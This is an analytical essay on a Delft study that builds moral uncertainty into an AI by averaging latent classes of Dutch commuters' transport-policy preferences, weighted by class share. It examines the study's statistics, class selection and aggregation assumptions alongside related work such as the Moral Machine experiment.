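# "Computer Says I Don't Know": representing moral uncertainty in AI with models of human choices

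## Why build a machine that is uncertain about morality

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct, even when one knows all the relevant non-moral facts. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus of Delft University of Technology proposed a way to build this uncertainty into an AI system. Researchers record people's choices in a morally loaded survey, sort the people statistically into a few classes with different priorities, and have the AI weight each class's verdict by that class's share of the population. Martinho and colleagues tried this on a survey of Dutch car commuters about transport policy. They compared a "morally certain" system with one set of priorities for everyone (the one-class AI) and a "morally uncertain" system that averages over three classes (the three-class AI). The two systems chose differently in 85 of 5,000 randomly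 generated pairs of policies, or 1.7 per cent.

That is a modest difference, as "Computer Says I Don't Know" acknowledges. The paper is interesting mostly for its method, which combines a philosophical account of how to act under moral uncertainty with a statistical tool from economics.

### Two routes to a moral machine

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give machines explicit moral principles or the ability to make moral decisions. The usual example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and has to hit someone. Martinho and colleagues also cite more ordinary cases. Amazon dropped a machine-learning tool that reportedly penalised female applicants, and COMPAS, a program used in US parole and bail decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending, was reportedly racially biased.

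Value alignment, a field close to machine ethics, aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, usually by learning from human judgments. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish the two fields mainly by method, with machine ethicists building explicit moral reasoning into the agent and alignment researchers typically using human feedback without writing down a moral theory. The boundary between the fields is blurry, and moral disagreement causes problems in both.

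The older approach in machine ethics is to program a moral theory into the machine. A consequentialist machine would judge actions by their results, and a deontological one would check them against duties. Researchers have built small systems of this kind, including one by Vanderelst and Winfield that simulates the consequences of its possible actions before acting. But the theories conflict, so whoever programs the machine has to pick one.

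Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. A theory that prioritises dignity may favour removal, while one that prioritises historical memory favours leaving the post up. Listing the relevant considerations does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on how the system compares them. Leaving the photograph up wins two to one if the system counts the points for each option, but the options can tie if it compares only the weightiest consideration for each.

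The other route is to ask people. In the best-known attempt, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched a website called the Moral Machine in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 such dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site had over 2.3 million participants, according to the paper's manuscript.

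Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. Among the 492,921 people who also filled in a questionnaire, no preference reversed when respondents were grouped by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Awad and colleagues took this relative agreement as a sign that machine ethics based on consensus might be possible.

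Their own data give reasons for caution. They grouped 130 countries by average answers and found three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American and French-influenced countries. The participants were also self-selected, so the averages may not match any country's population. Popular preferences can also conflict with carefully considered principles. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out any distinction between victims by age.

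Even when people agree on the direction of their preferences, a machine also needs weights to trade those preferences off against each other. Two people who both prefer to save more lives and to save the young can still disagree about whether to save one child or three pensioners.

People disagree about morality much as moral theories do, and a designer has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Martinho and colleagues describe two unattractive options. A system could store every individual's preferences, which they fear would be too slow for split-second decisions. Whether it would be depends on what the system stores, since a computer can add up a few thousand weighted scores almost instantly. The other option is to average everybody into a single profile, which risks losing minority views. Their classes are a compromise, which they justify with a theory that philosophers developed for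 a different purpose.

### Credence and choice-worthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) introduce the subject in *Moral Uncertainty* with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a meal out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all this but doesn't know whether she is obliged to donate, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

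Alice's moral uncertainty is something one person can have alone. It differs from moral disagreement, in which people hold different moral views and may each be fully confident in their own.

Two concepts make her problem tractable. Her credence in a moral theory is her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that the theory is correct. The choice-worthiness of an option is how good the option is according to a given theory, or, as MacAskill and colleagues define it, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted average:

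$$W(a) = \sum_t C(t) \cdot W_t(a)$$

Here *a* is an action, *C(t)* is the credence in theory *t*, and *W_t(a)* is the choice-worthiness of *a* according to *t*. Suppose Alice divides her credence between an impartial view that strangers matter as much as she does and a partial view that her own life comes first. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Impartial view (credence 0.3) | Partial view (credence 0.7) | Expected choice-worthiness |
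|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 40 | 5 | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 |
| Restaurant | 2 | 10 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 |

Alice should buy the nets, although she thinks the partial view is more likely to be right. The formula weighs stakes as well as confidence, and far more is at stake on the impartial view. The restaurant would be the better choice only if her credence in the impartial view fell below about 0.12.

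The result in this example also depends on the scale each theory uses. Multiplying both numbers in the partial column by ten makes the restaurant win by 70.6 to 47, even though the order and ratio of those two numbers stay the same. The sum makes sense only if both theories measure choice-worthiness on a common scale, and it is far from obvious what would determine that scale. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts comparing values across theories among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary factual uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their default rule needs exceptions and defend other rules for cases where the expectation is not well defined.

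### From uncertain people to uncertain machines

Kyle Bogosian applied this framework to AI in a 2017 article in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He argued that projects to implement moral reasoning in machines had failed to deal with the disagreement among moral philosophers. He saw little hope in a compromise between the theories, and concluded that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Such a machine would have some credence in each of several theories and act on their combined verdict, so nobody would need to settle moral philosophy before using it.

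To combine moral theories, Bogosian turned to work that William MacAskill had begun in a 2014 Oxford thesis, which treats moral uncertainty as a vote among the theories, with each vote weighted by credence in the theory. Martinho and colleagues say the voting idea overcomes the objection that moral theories are incomparable. That seems too strong a claim for the formula above, which is the part they use. Voting methods can handle a theory that only ranks options, but the formula is a weighted sum, so it needs the theories to share a common scale. Martinho and colleagues acknowledge that they use a restricted version of the framework.

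In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the special issue that carried Bogosian's article, observed that his approach seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being it. Many moral theorists, they noted, would contest this. They also suspected that a procedure for adjudicating between advocates of rival theories is more political than moral. There is also a risk of regress, since people who disagree about theories will presumably disagree about how much credence to give each one. Bogosian admitted that some errors would follow but saw no alternative. The editors replied that one could always keep a human in the loop.

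That reply raises a more basic dispute over whether machines should make moral decisions at all. *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) examines part of this dispute, a 2019 critique by van Wynsberghe and Robbins of the supposed need for such agents and a 2020 rebuttal by Formosa and Ryan. *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) gives a wider view of the field through a survey of scholars who had published on AI ethics. Its four authors, who include all three who wrote the moral-uncertainty paper, invited 277 scholars between June and December 2020, and 50 completed the survey.

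The survey used Q-methodology, a technique for finding shared points of view. Each scholar sorted 45 statements about artificial moral agents (systems with some degree of moral reasoning) into columns from −5 (strongest disagreement) to +5 (strongest agreement). The outermost columns held few statements, so the scholars had to weigh the statements against one another. The researchers then grouped scholars who had sorted the statements similarly and found five perspectives.

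One of these holds that artificial moral agents must be morally uncertain. Its adherents think that AI will inevitably face morally sensitive situations, and that prohibitions and outside checks will not be enough to make it safe. One participant argued that a highly general AI could behave arbitrarily badly if it were committed to the wrong principles and had no moral uncertainty. But the scholars most enthusiastic about machine ethics rejected this idea because they want machines to be sure of their moral decisions. Moral uncertainty is in the bottom column of their shared ranking.

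Another group held that machines cannot moralise because computers lack the conceptual understanding that moral assessment requires and because ethics does not reduce to an algorithm. A different group shared the doubt about algorithms and concluded that engineers should verify that systems are transparent, accountable and predictable. The last and smallest group expected machines to use logic to become better moral agents than humans. These scholars strongly rejected the suggestion that a machine facing an ethical dilemma should consult society's preferences, which is more or less what the Delft method does.

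Q-methodology identifies which views exist but does not reliably measure how common they are, so the survey cannot show whether most experts are for or against uncertain machines. It does show that the case for the Delft method has separable parts, because a scholar can accept that machines should be morally uncertain and still deny that the uncertainty should come from a survey of the public.

### The two missing quantities

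Using the formula requires a credence *C(t)* for every theory and a choice-worthiness *W_t(a)* for every option under every theory, but the framework provides neither. MacAskill and colleagues largely set aside the question of what credences one ought to have in moral theories. This gap is less of a problem for Alice, who has some confidence of her own to draw on, than for a machine, which has none until someone provides it.

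Martinho and colleagues obtain both quantities from a discrete-choice model, a statistical model that infers how much people value the features of options from the options they choose. In place of choice-worthiness they put utility, the number that such a model gives an option; here it is a weighted sum of the option's consequences. In place of credence they put class share, the estimated fraction of the population in a latent class. A latent class is a group of people with similar weights, whom nobody observes as a group and whom the model infers from their choices. With *P(t)* for the share of class *t* and *V_t(a)* for the utility that its members give to action *a*, the formula becomes:

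$$V(a) = \sum_t P(t) \cdot V_t(a)$$

"Computer Says I Don't Know" narrows the meaning of "moral theory" to a list of weights, such as how much a class cares about road deaths compared with car tax. It deliberately does not match these lists to consequentialism, deontology or any other school.

"Computer Says I Don't Know" describes the move from choice-worthiness to utility as a matter of semantics, but the two concepts differ in substance. Choice-worthiness concerns the reasons for an action, while utility, as the paper estimates it, summarises what respondents chose. A commuter who opposes a policy because it raises her own car tax may be revealing more about her budget than about her morals. The paper treats the move from credence to class share as the more significant step. Shares can replace credences mathematically because both lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But a share measures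 moral disagreement, so people who were each certain of their own view but disagreed with one another would still produce a "morally uncertain" AI.

The result belongs partly to machine ethics and partly to value alignment. Baum and Slavkovik use essentially the same weighted sum to handle uncertainty, but they treat pooling different people's views as a separate operation. The Delft method combines the two by using the weighted sum with weights that come from pooling. Baum and Slavkovik warn that pooling only moves the moral choices, since someone must still decide whose views count and how to measure them. The Dutch study, for example, surveyed regular car commuters but not cyclists or people who live beside the road.

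## Estimating moral classes from people's choices

### The survey

The commuters' answers come from an earlier study with a different aim. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) tested whether people dislike trading lives for money so much that the trade itself puts them off a policy. In February 2017 they surveyed 99 members of a market-research panel (63 men and 36 women, average age 49) who drove to work at least three times a week.

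Each respondent supported or opposed 16 national transport policies, one at a time. Opposing a policy meant keeping things as they were. Every policy changed four things:

- car tax, by €300 a year up or down for each car owner
- travel time, by 20 minutes per working day for each car commuter
- serious traffic injuries, by 100 a year in the whole country
- traffic deaths, by 5 a year in the whole country

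Each of the four consequences could go up or down, which made 16 possible policies. All 99 respondents judged every policy, including odd ones with fewer injuries but more deaths, for a total of 1,584 choices. The researchers had used a pilot study to choose the sizes of the changes, so that each would matter about equally to respondents.

Nearly everyone (98 per cent) supported the policy that improved all four things, and 2 per cent supported the one that made all four worse. Responses to policies with trade-offs are more informative. One policy cut tax and travel time but increased injuries and deaths, and 29 per cent supported it. The opposite policy reduced injuries and deaths but increased tax and travel time, and 44 per cent supported it.

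### From choices to weights

Discrete-choice models are common in transport, health and marketing research, as Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff note in *Models of Moral Decision Making*. In theirs, Martinho and colleagues write the utility of policy *j* as a weighted sum of its consequences:

$$V_j = \beta_{tax}\, tax_j + \beta_{time}\, time_j + \beta_{inj}\, inj_j + \beta_{fat}\, fat_j$$

Each consequence equals +1 if it increases and −1 if it decreases. The β's are the weights to estimate, and a negative weight means people dislike an increase. A single number, α, represents the status quo and captures any general tendency to oppose change.

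People are not perfectly consistent, and the four consequences leave out things they may care about. The model therefore adds a random error to each utility. Under the usual assumption about how these errors are distributed, the chance that someone supports the policy follows the logit formula:

$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{e^{V_j} + e^{\alpha}}$$

If the policy and the status quo have equal utility, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A computer then searches for the weights that make the 1,584 recorded choices as probable as possible.

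With one set of weights for everybody, the estimates are −0.98 for tax, −0.52 for time, −1.11 for injuries and −0.79 for deaths, with α at 0.93. The cheap but dangerous policy then has a utility of 0.98 + 0.52 − 1.11 − 0.79 = −0.40, and the formula gives it 21 per cent support, compared with the actual 29 per cent. For the safe but costly policy, the formula gives 37 per cent, compared with the actual 44 per cent. The one-class model therefore underestimates support for two exactly opposite policies, as one would expect if it averages over people with opposite priorities.

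The paper makes a small mistake with α. The constant belongs to the status quo, so it should count against every policy. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022), the lead author's doctoral dissertation, shows the calculation behind the published utilities. That calculation adds α to each policy's own score instead. This doesn't affect an AI's choice between two policies, because both scores rise by the same amount, but it would matter if the AI could also keep the status quo. For example, the safe but costly policy has a published one-class utility of 1.33, when its utility is actually 0.52 below that of the status quo.

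### Finding groups nobody can observe

The latent-class model gives each class its own β's and its own α. The chance that a random person supports a policy is then the average of the classes' chances, weighted by their shares:

$$P(\text{support}) = \sum_t P(t) \cdot P_t(\text{support})$$

The evidence for the classes is in the pattern of each person's 16 answers. Someone who backs almost every tax cut, whatever it does to road safety, gives answers that are very improbable under safety-minded weights and quite probable under tax-minded ones. For respondent *n*, with answers *y* to the 16 policies, the probability of the whole pattern is

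$$L_n = \sum_t P(t) \prod_{s=1}^{16} P_t(y_{ns})$$

The computer adjusts the shares and all the weights together to maximize the product of these probabilities over the 99 respondents, without having to assign anyone firmly to one class.

The analyst picks the four consequences, the form of the utility function and the number of classes. Martinho and colleagues stress that the classes and their sizes emerge from the data rather than being picked beforehand, which is true of the weights and the shares.

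### How many classes?

Adding a class always improves the fit, or at least never worsens it, since the model has more numbers to adjust. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. Martinho and colleagues use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

$$BIC = k \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of estimated parameters, *N* the number of observations and *L* the probability of the recorded choices under the best-fitting weights. A lower value is better. Each new class adds six parameters: four weights, a constant and a share.

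| Classes | Parameters | ln *L* | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −721.2 | 1479.3 |
| 2 | 11 | −659.6 | 1400.3 |
| 3 | 17 | −622.1 | 1369.5 |
| 4 | 23 | −595.8 | 1361.0 |

The researchers stopped at four classes, where BIC was still falling. They acknowledge that BIC favoured four or more classes, but judged that too many to interpret meaningfully and used a simpler measure, the percentage improvement in ln *L* over the one-class model. The second class adds 8.5 per cent, the third 5.2 and the fourth 3.7, just below their cut-off of 4 per cent. They give no reason for choosing that cut-off. The fourth class would exceed it if compared with the three-class model, over which it improves ln *L* by 4.2 per cent.

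The published BIC values also count each of the 1,584 choices as a separate observation. One person's 16 answers are hardly independent, so *N* should arguably be 99, the number of participants. This strengthens the preference for four classes, with a BIC of about 1297 compared with 1322 for three.

In the paper's conclusion, Martinho and colleagues argue that criteria like BIC help a designer find the optimal amount of moral heterogeneity to put into an AI. Yet they overruled the criterion in their own analysis, choosing fewer classes so that people could understand them. That is a respectable practice, but it is hard to square with their conclusion. They also expect that beyond a handful of classes, the benefit of adding more won't justify the added complexity, and that a model of every individual's morality would most likely be statistically inferior to one that groups like-minded people.

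The 2018 analysis of the same choices gives some reason to doubt this. Chorus and colleagues fitted a model without classes, in which each weight varies continuously from person to person, and estimated the centre and spread of each weight's distribution. This model has 10 parameters, fewer than half as many as the four-class model, yet it fits better, with a ln *L* of −585.6. Its BIC is about 1245. These commuters seem to differ by degree more than they fall into three classes. The classes may still be worth having because a person can inspect them, which is a separate argument from statistical optimality.

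A more basic problem is that the number of classes BIC supports depends on the sample size. With ten times as many respondents and the same mix of moral views, a real but subtle class would improve the fit about ten times as much, while the penalty would barely rise. The "optimal" amount of moral uncertainty would then grow with the number of people surveyed.

### The three classes

Martinho and colleagues named the classes after looking at the weights. Standard errors are in brackets.

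| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class share | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Equivalent number of respondents | 14 | 64 | 21 |
| Car tax (€300) | −2.56 (0.34) | −0.97 (0.12) | −1.02 (0.19) |
| Travel time (20 minutes) | −0.12 (0.25) | −0.33 (0.11) | −1.72 (0.26) |
| Serious injuries (100) | −0.21 (0.29) | −1.92 (0.17) | −0.75 (0.19) |
| Deaths (5) | −0.56 (0.30) | −1.41 (0.14) | −0.36 (0.19) |
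| Constant for opposing (α) | −0.52 (0.36) | 1.52 (0.14) | 1.24 (0.22) |

Using three classes improves the prediction of support for the cheap but dangerous policy. Under these weights, 92 per cent of the financially-driven would support it, as would 60 per cent of the efficient and 3 per cent of the want-it-alls. Weighted by class share, this comes to 27 per cent, much closer to the actual 29 per cent than the one-class model's 21 per cent. For the safe but costly policy, the three-class model predicts 44 per cent support, which matches the survey.

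The scale of the weights may differ between classes, which becomes a problem when an AI adds them up, so ratios of weights are easier to interpret than the weights themselves. One such ratio is the annual tax cut per car owner that would make up for five more deaths a year. It is about €66 for the financially-driven, €106 for the efficient and €437 for the want-it-all's.

The class names need careful reading because the ranking of the weights partly reflects the amounts that the researchers put in the survey. Martinho and colleagues describe the want-it-all's as especially concerned about injuries because the class's largest weight, −1.92, is on injuries. But that weight is for 100 injuries, while the weight on deaths is for five deaths. Per person, the class counts one death as heavily as about 15 serious injuries.

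Similarly, the paper says that the financially-driven care only about tax, because no other weight in that class is statistically significant. But the class has the equivalent of only 14 people, so the lack of significance is weak evidence of indifference. Their estimated weight on deaths is −0.56, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to −1.15, and a weight of −1.15 would be nearly half their weight on tax. An AI built on these numbers would treat the −0.56 estimate as a fact about one moral outlook in Dutch society.

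The class shares are also uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, the efficient class could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to three and a half times the size of the financially-driven class. The paper later uses these shares as credences, so the uncertainty carries over to the weight each outlook gets, but its calculations use only the point estimates.

### Morals or self-interest

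The sample is a poor guide to Dutch morality in general. Chorus and colleagues say their study focused on methodology and was not meant to establish what the Dutch think about transport policy. A larger and broader sample would fix the small numbers, but it would not separate moral concern from self-interest in people's choices.

The survey told respondents that the tax and travel-time changes would apply to everyone "including yourself", so the weight on tax mixes views about fair taxation with the wish to save €300. The safety weights are not purely altruistic either, since respondents could imagine being injured themselves, although Chorus and colleagues think this played a limited role because the chances are so small. Martinho and colleagues assume that the weights reveal morality because the trade-offs involve human well-being. That seems reasonable for injuries and deaths, but much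 less so for the "efficient" wish to get to work sooner.

Economists have long known about this problem. In their review of 277 studies, *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) return to John Harsanyi's idea that each person has two sets of preferences, a personal one based on their own and their family's interests and a moral one. They warn that standard choice models leave out the moral advantages and disadvantages of a decision and may therefore mislead policymakers. A survey could try to separate the two sets, for instance by asking people to judge policies that affect only others. Chorus and colleagues suggest comparing respondents who answer as citizens with those who answer as politicians. The data behind the three classes don't include either experiment.

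### Prohibitions and taboos

In a linear utility function, a large enough gain in one attribute can make up for a loss in any other. If five extra deaths lower utility by 1.41 units, a large enough tax cut will always make up for them. Many people reject this and hold that a government must never accept more deaths in exchange for lower taxes. The model cannot represent such a rule. It can only approximate it by giving deaths a very large weight, which a large enough tax cut could still outweigh.

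Martinho and colleagues recognise that a linear function is limiting and propose three alternatives for future work. One is random regret minimisation, in which people try to avoid choosing an option that is worse than a rejected one on some point. Chorus and colleagues note that the 2017 survey cannot be used to test this, because it offered only two options and two levels of each consequence. Another is lexicographic choice, in which a person chooses by the most important consequence and considers the next only to break a tie. This comes closest to a real prohibition, but it produces a ranking, and the paper's formula averages scores.

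The remaining proposal is taboo trade-off aversion, the subject of the 2018 study. The idea comes from the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock, who observed that people resist exchanging "sacred" values such as life for "secular" ones such as money. The taboo runs in one direction, so paying money to save lives is fine. Chorus and colleagues add a penalty τ to the utility of any policy that makes injuries or deaths worse while improving tax or travel time:

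$$V_j = \sum_m \beta_m x_{jm} + \tau \cdot I_j$$

*I_j* is 1 if the policy contains at least one such trade and 0 otherwise, and *x_jm* is the change in consequence *m*. Nine of the 16 policies contained such a trade. In the simplest version of the model, the estimated penalty was −0.44, somewhat less than the weight of 20 minutes' extra travel a day.

The evidence for this penalty is mixed. It was significant at the 5 per cent level only on a one-tailed test, and adding it improved ln *L* by less than two points, too little to justify an extra parameter by BIC. The improvement was 22 points when the constant and the penalty could vary between people, but under seven when all the weights could vary, which suggests that some of the apparent aversion was ordinary disagreement about tax and safety. The model with the 22-point gain also implies that the penalty is positive for about a third of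 people, meaning that they like a policy better for containing a taboo trade, though this may be an artefact of assuming a bell curve.

The taboo penalty raises the tax cut needed to make up for more deaths, but it does not rule out the trade. In the one-class model, the tax cut that makes up for five more deaths is about €240 a year without the penalty and about €320 with it.

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) later fitted the same idea to much better data in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, which combines the taboo penalty with latent classes. They ran two Dutch surveys in July 2023. In the first, 708 people chose between health-insurance policies that differed in monthly premium and in the number of patients who would die for lack of coverage. The researchers found three classes. People in the class most sensitive to deaths (31 per cent of respondents) would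 pay about €38 a month to avoid a policy that cuts premiums but leads to more deaths. Those in the most cost-conscious class (17 per cent) would pay about €7.

Unlike the Delft study, this one also covered moral beliefs. Members of the death-sensitive class were more likely than members of the largest class to say that there is an obligation to care for the vulnerable. This is some evidence that a latent class can reflect a moral outlook and not just a preference for low premiums. The second survey, in which 691 people answered questions about organ transplants, was less encouraging. It found no significant penalty overall, and only one of four classes showed a penalty, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

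Smeele and colleagues also fixed the penalty at zero in any class where it came out significantly positive, because a positive value would contradict the theory. This is defensible in a test of taboo aversion, but harder to defend when building an AI that should reflect people's actual values, because the researchers are then overriding the values they estimated from people's choices. They also accept that people who refuse certain trades outright may need a different kind of model.

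### Sorting situations instead of people

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) group human judgments differently. They collected verdicts of blame, neutral or support from 101 participants on 300 short scenarios involving six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying to support someone. For each action, an algorithm groups scenarios that drew a similar spread of verdicts. Killing to protect someone, for example, may split into several groups, some that people mostly excuse and others that they mostly condemn. A language model then describes what the scenarios in each group have in common, so that the system can assign new scenarios to a group.

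The system agreed with the majority verdict in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent for language models given the scenarios directly. Morlat and colleagues built it with modest open-weight models, and stronger ones might narrow the gap. The number of contexts again depends on the researchers' choice of two similarity thresholds, which they set after trials on artificial data.

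The Delft method keeps the situation fixed and sorts people into classes. Morlat and colleagues do nearly the reverse, pooling people and sorting situations. When 59 per cent of their participants supported a farmer who shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night, the system kept that split but not who was on which side, or whether the same people disagreed with the majority in other situations. The Delft classes preserve that information, but only for one kind of decision. The weights for car tax and traffic deaths don't indicate what a want-it-all would think about the farmer, so an AI that had to handle both kinds of decision would need a new survey, and quite possibly new classes.

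## Combining the classes into a decision

### One decision, worked through

The three-class AI scores a policy by averaging the classes' utilities, weighted by class share. Two of the survey's 16 policies show what this can do. Both cut car tax. Policy 9 also reduces injuries, but it lengthens journeys and increases deaths. Policy 11 shortens journeys and reduces deaths, but it increases injuries. These are the utilities that Martinho and colleagues published:

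| | Class share | Policy 9 | Policy 11 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | 1.570 | 2.512 | 11, by 0.942 |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | 2.669 | 2.305 | 9, by 0.364 |
| Efficient | 22% | 0.925 | 3.595 | 11, by 2.670 |
| Weighted average | | 2.141 | 2.612 | 11, by 0.471 |

Nearly two-thirds of the commuters belong to the want-it-all class, which prefers policy 9, yet the AI picks policy 11. The want-it-all's have only a mild preference, while the efficient class's preference for policy 11 is about seven times as strong. The rule is designed to weigh stakes as well as numbers, which is also why Alice's bed nets won although she thought the partial view more likely. Whether that is fair to the want-it-all's depends on whether a utility of 1 means the same thing in every class.

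The one-class AI also picks policy 11, by 2.107 to 1.703. So the policy the majority class prefers is not chosen here, whether or not the AI is "morally uncertain".

### Why the two AIs almost always agree

The two AIs rank all 16 original policies in the same order. For a harder test, Martinho and colleagues generated 5,000 random pairs of policies in which each consequence could take any value between the survey's extremes, such as a tax cut of €150 instead of €300. The 85 disagreements came from this test, and all were near-ties in which each AI scored the two policies within about 0.15 of each other. By the three-class AI's weights, a gap of that size is worth less than €40 a year in car tax.

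Martinho and colleagues do not explain why disagreement is so rare, but one can calculate the reason from their tables. Each class's utility is a weighted sum of the consequences, and a weighted average of weighted sums is just another weighted sum:

$$\sum_t P(t) \sum_m \beta_{mt}\, x_m = \sum_m \Big(\sum_t P(t)\, \beta_{mt}\Big) x_m$$

The bracket on the right contains no policy, so a programmer can work it out once and then delete the classes. What remains is a single set of weights (shown here without their minus signs):

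| | Tax | Time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-class AI | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| One-class AI | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Ratio | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

Multiplying every weight by the same number would not change any decision, so only the differences between the ratios matter, and they are small. The three-class AI puts relatively more weight on deaths and less on travel time. This fits the three disagreements the paper illustrates, in which the one-class AI favours a quicker journey and the three-class AI favours safety.

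*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) gives a formula for converting this similarity into a rate of disagreement. If the options vary evenly in all directions, two sets of weights, treated as vectors, disagree on a fraction of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The angle here is about 2.5 degrees, so the AIs should disagree on about 1.4 per cent of pairs. They actually disagreed on 1.7 per cent, which is close given that the random policies came from a box rather than a sphere.

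The same formula gives a rough idea of how often each AI sides with each class:

| | Three-class AI | One-class AI |
|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 74% | 75% |
| Want-it-all's | 92% | 91% |
| Efficient | 78% | 79% |

These differences are tiny, but they are in the opposite direction from what the paper's argument suggests. Martinho and colleagues introduced classes partly because averaging everyone into one profile might lose minority views. In their example, the AI with classes is slightly closer to the majority and further from both minorities.

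Feffer and colleagues found a more general problem for minorities when an AI averages the weights of two groups. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller fraction of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. This result assumes that both groups' weights have the same overall size, which is why a small class with strong preferences can do better in the Dutch data. If people instead answer strategically because they know their answers will program a machine, the majority wins every disputed case whenever the answers settle into a stable outcome.

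### The argument from speed

The three-class AI does average, and its speed doesn't depend on the number of classes, although Martinho and colleagues present the classes as a way to avoid both "averaging efforts" and slow calculations. With linear utilities, a designer could estimate separate weights for each of a million people, average them in advance and load the resulting four numbers into the machine, which would then decide as fast as the three-class AI.

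Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) had already done this on a large scale in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They estimated a separate set of weights for each visitor, covering 23 features such as the number of victims and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged all the sets into one in advance, because a car would have only a split second to decide.

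To check how much this shortcut loses, Noothigattu and colleagues also compared the averaged weights with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods picked the same option 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. The individual models are probably rough, since each visitor answered only about 14 questions on average. Grouping similar people might well give better estimates, and it certainly gives a more readable summary of a society's disagreements. These are better reasons for using classes than speed, although speed would become a reason again if the utilities were not linear, because it might then be impossible to combine the classes into one set of weights.

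### The case for the three-class AI

Martinho and colleagues say there is no clear-cut answer to which AI should prevail when the two disagree, but in general they would prefer the morally uncertain one. It has a basis in the philosophy of moral uncertainty, it is practical, and its three classes explain the survey answers much better than a single set of weights does, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

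The last point is true of the three-class model but not of the AI. The model predicts well because it keeps the classes separate, so it can predict that the financially-driven will support a policy that the want-it-all's oppose. The AI merges the classes into one set of weights before it decides. The one-class estimates are, by construction, the single set of weights that best fits the 1,584 choices, so the merged weights fit them worse or, at best, equally well.

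The remaining argument is the philosophical one that, if people's moral views differ, an AI should arguably give each view influence in proportion to its support, regardless of which method best predicts a typical answer. This position is reasonable, but statistical fit doesn't support it, and one would still have to show that averaging is the right way to do this.

### The option of doing nothing

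A government can usually reject both policies, so each policy must also be compared with doing nothing. The published policy scores include α, the constant for opposing change, which belongs in the status quo's score. The comparison therefore subtracts α twice, once to remove it from the policy's score and once to add it to the status quo's. The average α across the classes is about 1.18, so a policy needs a published score above 2.35 to beat doing nothing.

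Eleven of the 16 policies have positive scores in the published table, but only policies 1, 2, 6, 11 and 12 reach 2.35. Policy 1 improves all four consequences, and each of the others worsens exactly one. The one-class AI would accept the same five policies.

Policy 11 passes narrowly and policy 9 fails. The want-it-all's would rather have neither, so an AI that was free to do nothing would adopt policy 11 against the wishes of 65 per cent of the population.

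Whether α belongs in the calculation is debatable. Reluctance to change could reflect a moral view, such as a belief that governments should not impose new harms on anyone, or it could be inertia or distrust of the proposals. If the designer removed α, eight policies, including policy 9, would beat doing nothing.

### What a unit of utility means

Averaging makes sense only if a utility of 1 means the same in every class, and the model doesn't guarantee that. A logit model can identify utility only up to scale, as Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*. Analysts usually fix the size of the random error and measure everything else relative to it.

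Suppose two people would trade tax against deaths at the same rate, but one answers consistently and the other is easily distracted. The model assigns larger weights on everything to the consistent person, whose answers are more predictable. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a health study in eight European countries, notes that researchers often interpret such differences in scale as differences in how consistently people choose. The weights in a class therefore reflect both how much its members care and how predictably they answer.

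The same effect helps explain why all four weights are larger in the three-class AI than in the one-class AI. A one-class model has to treat disagreement between people as random error, which makes its weights smaller.

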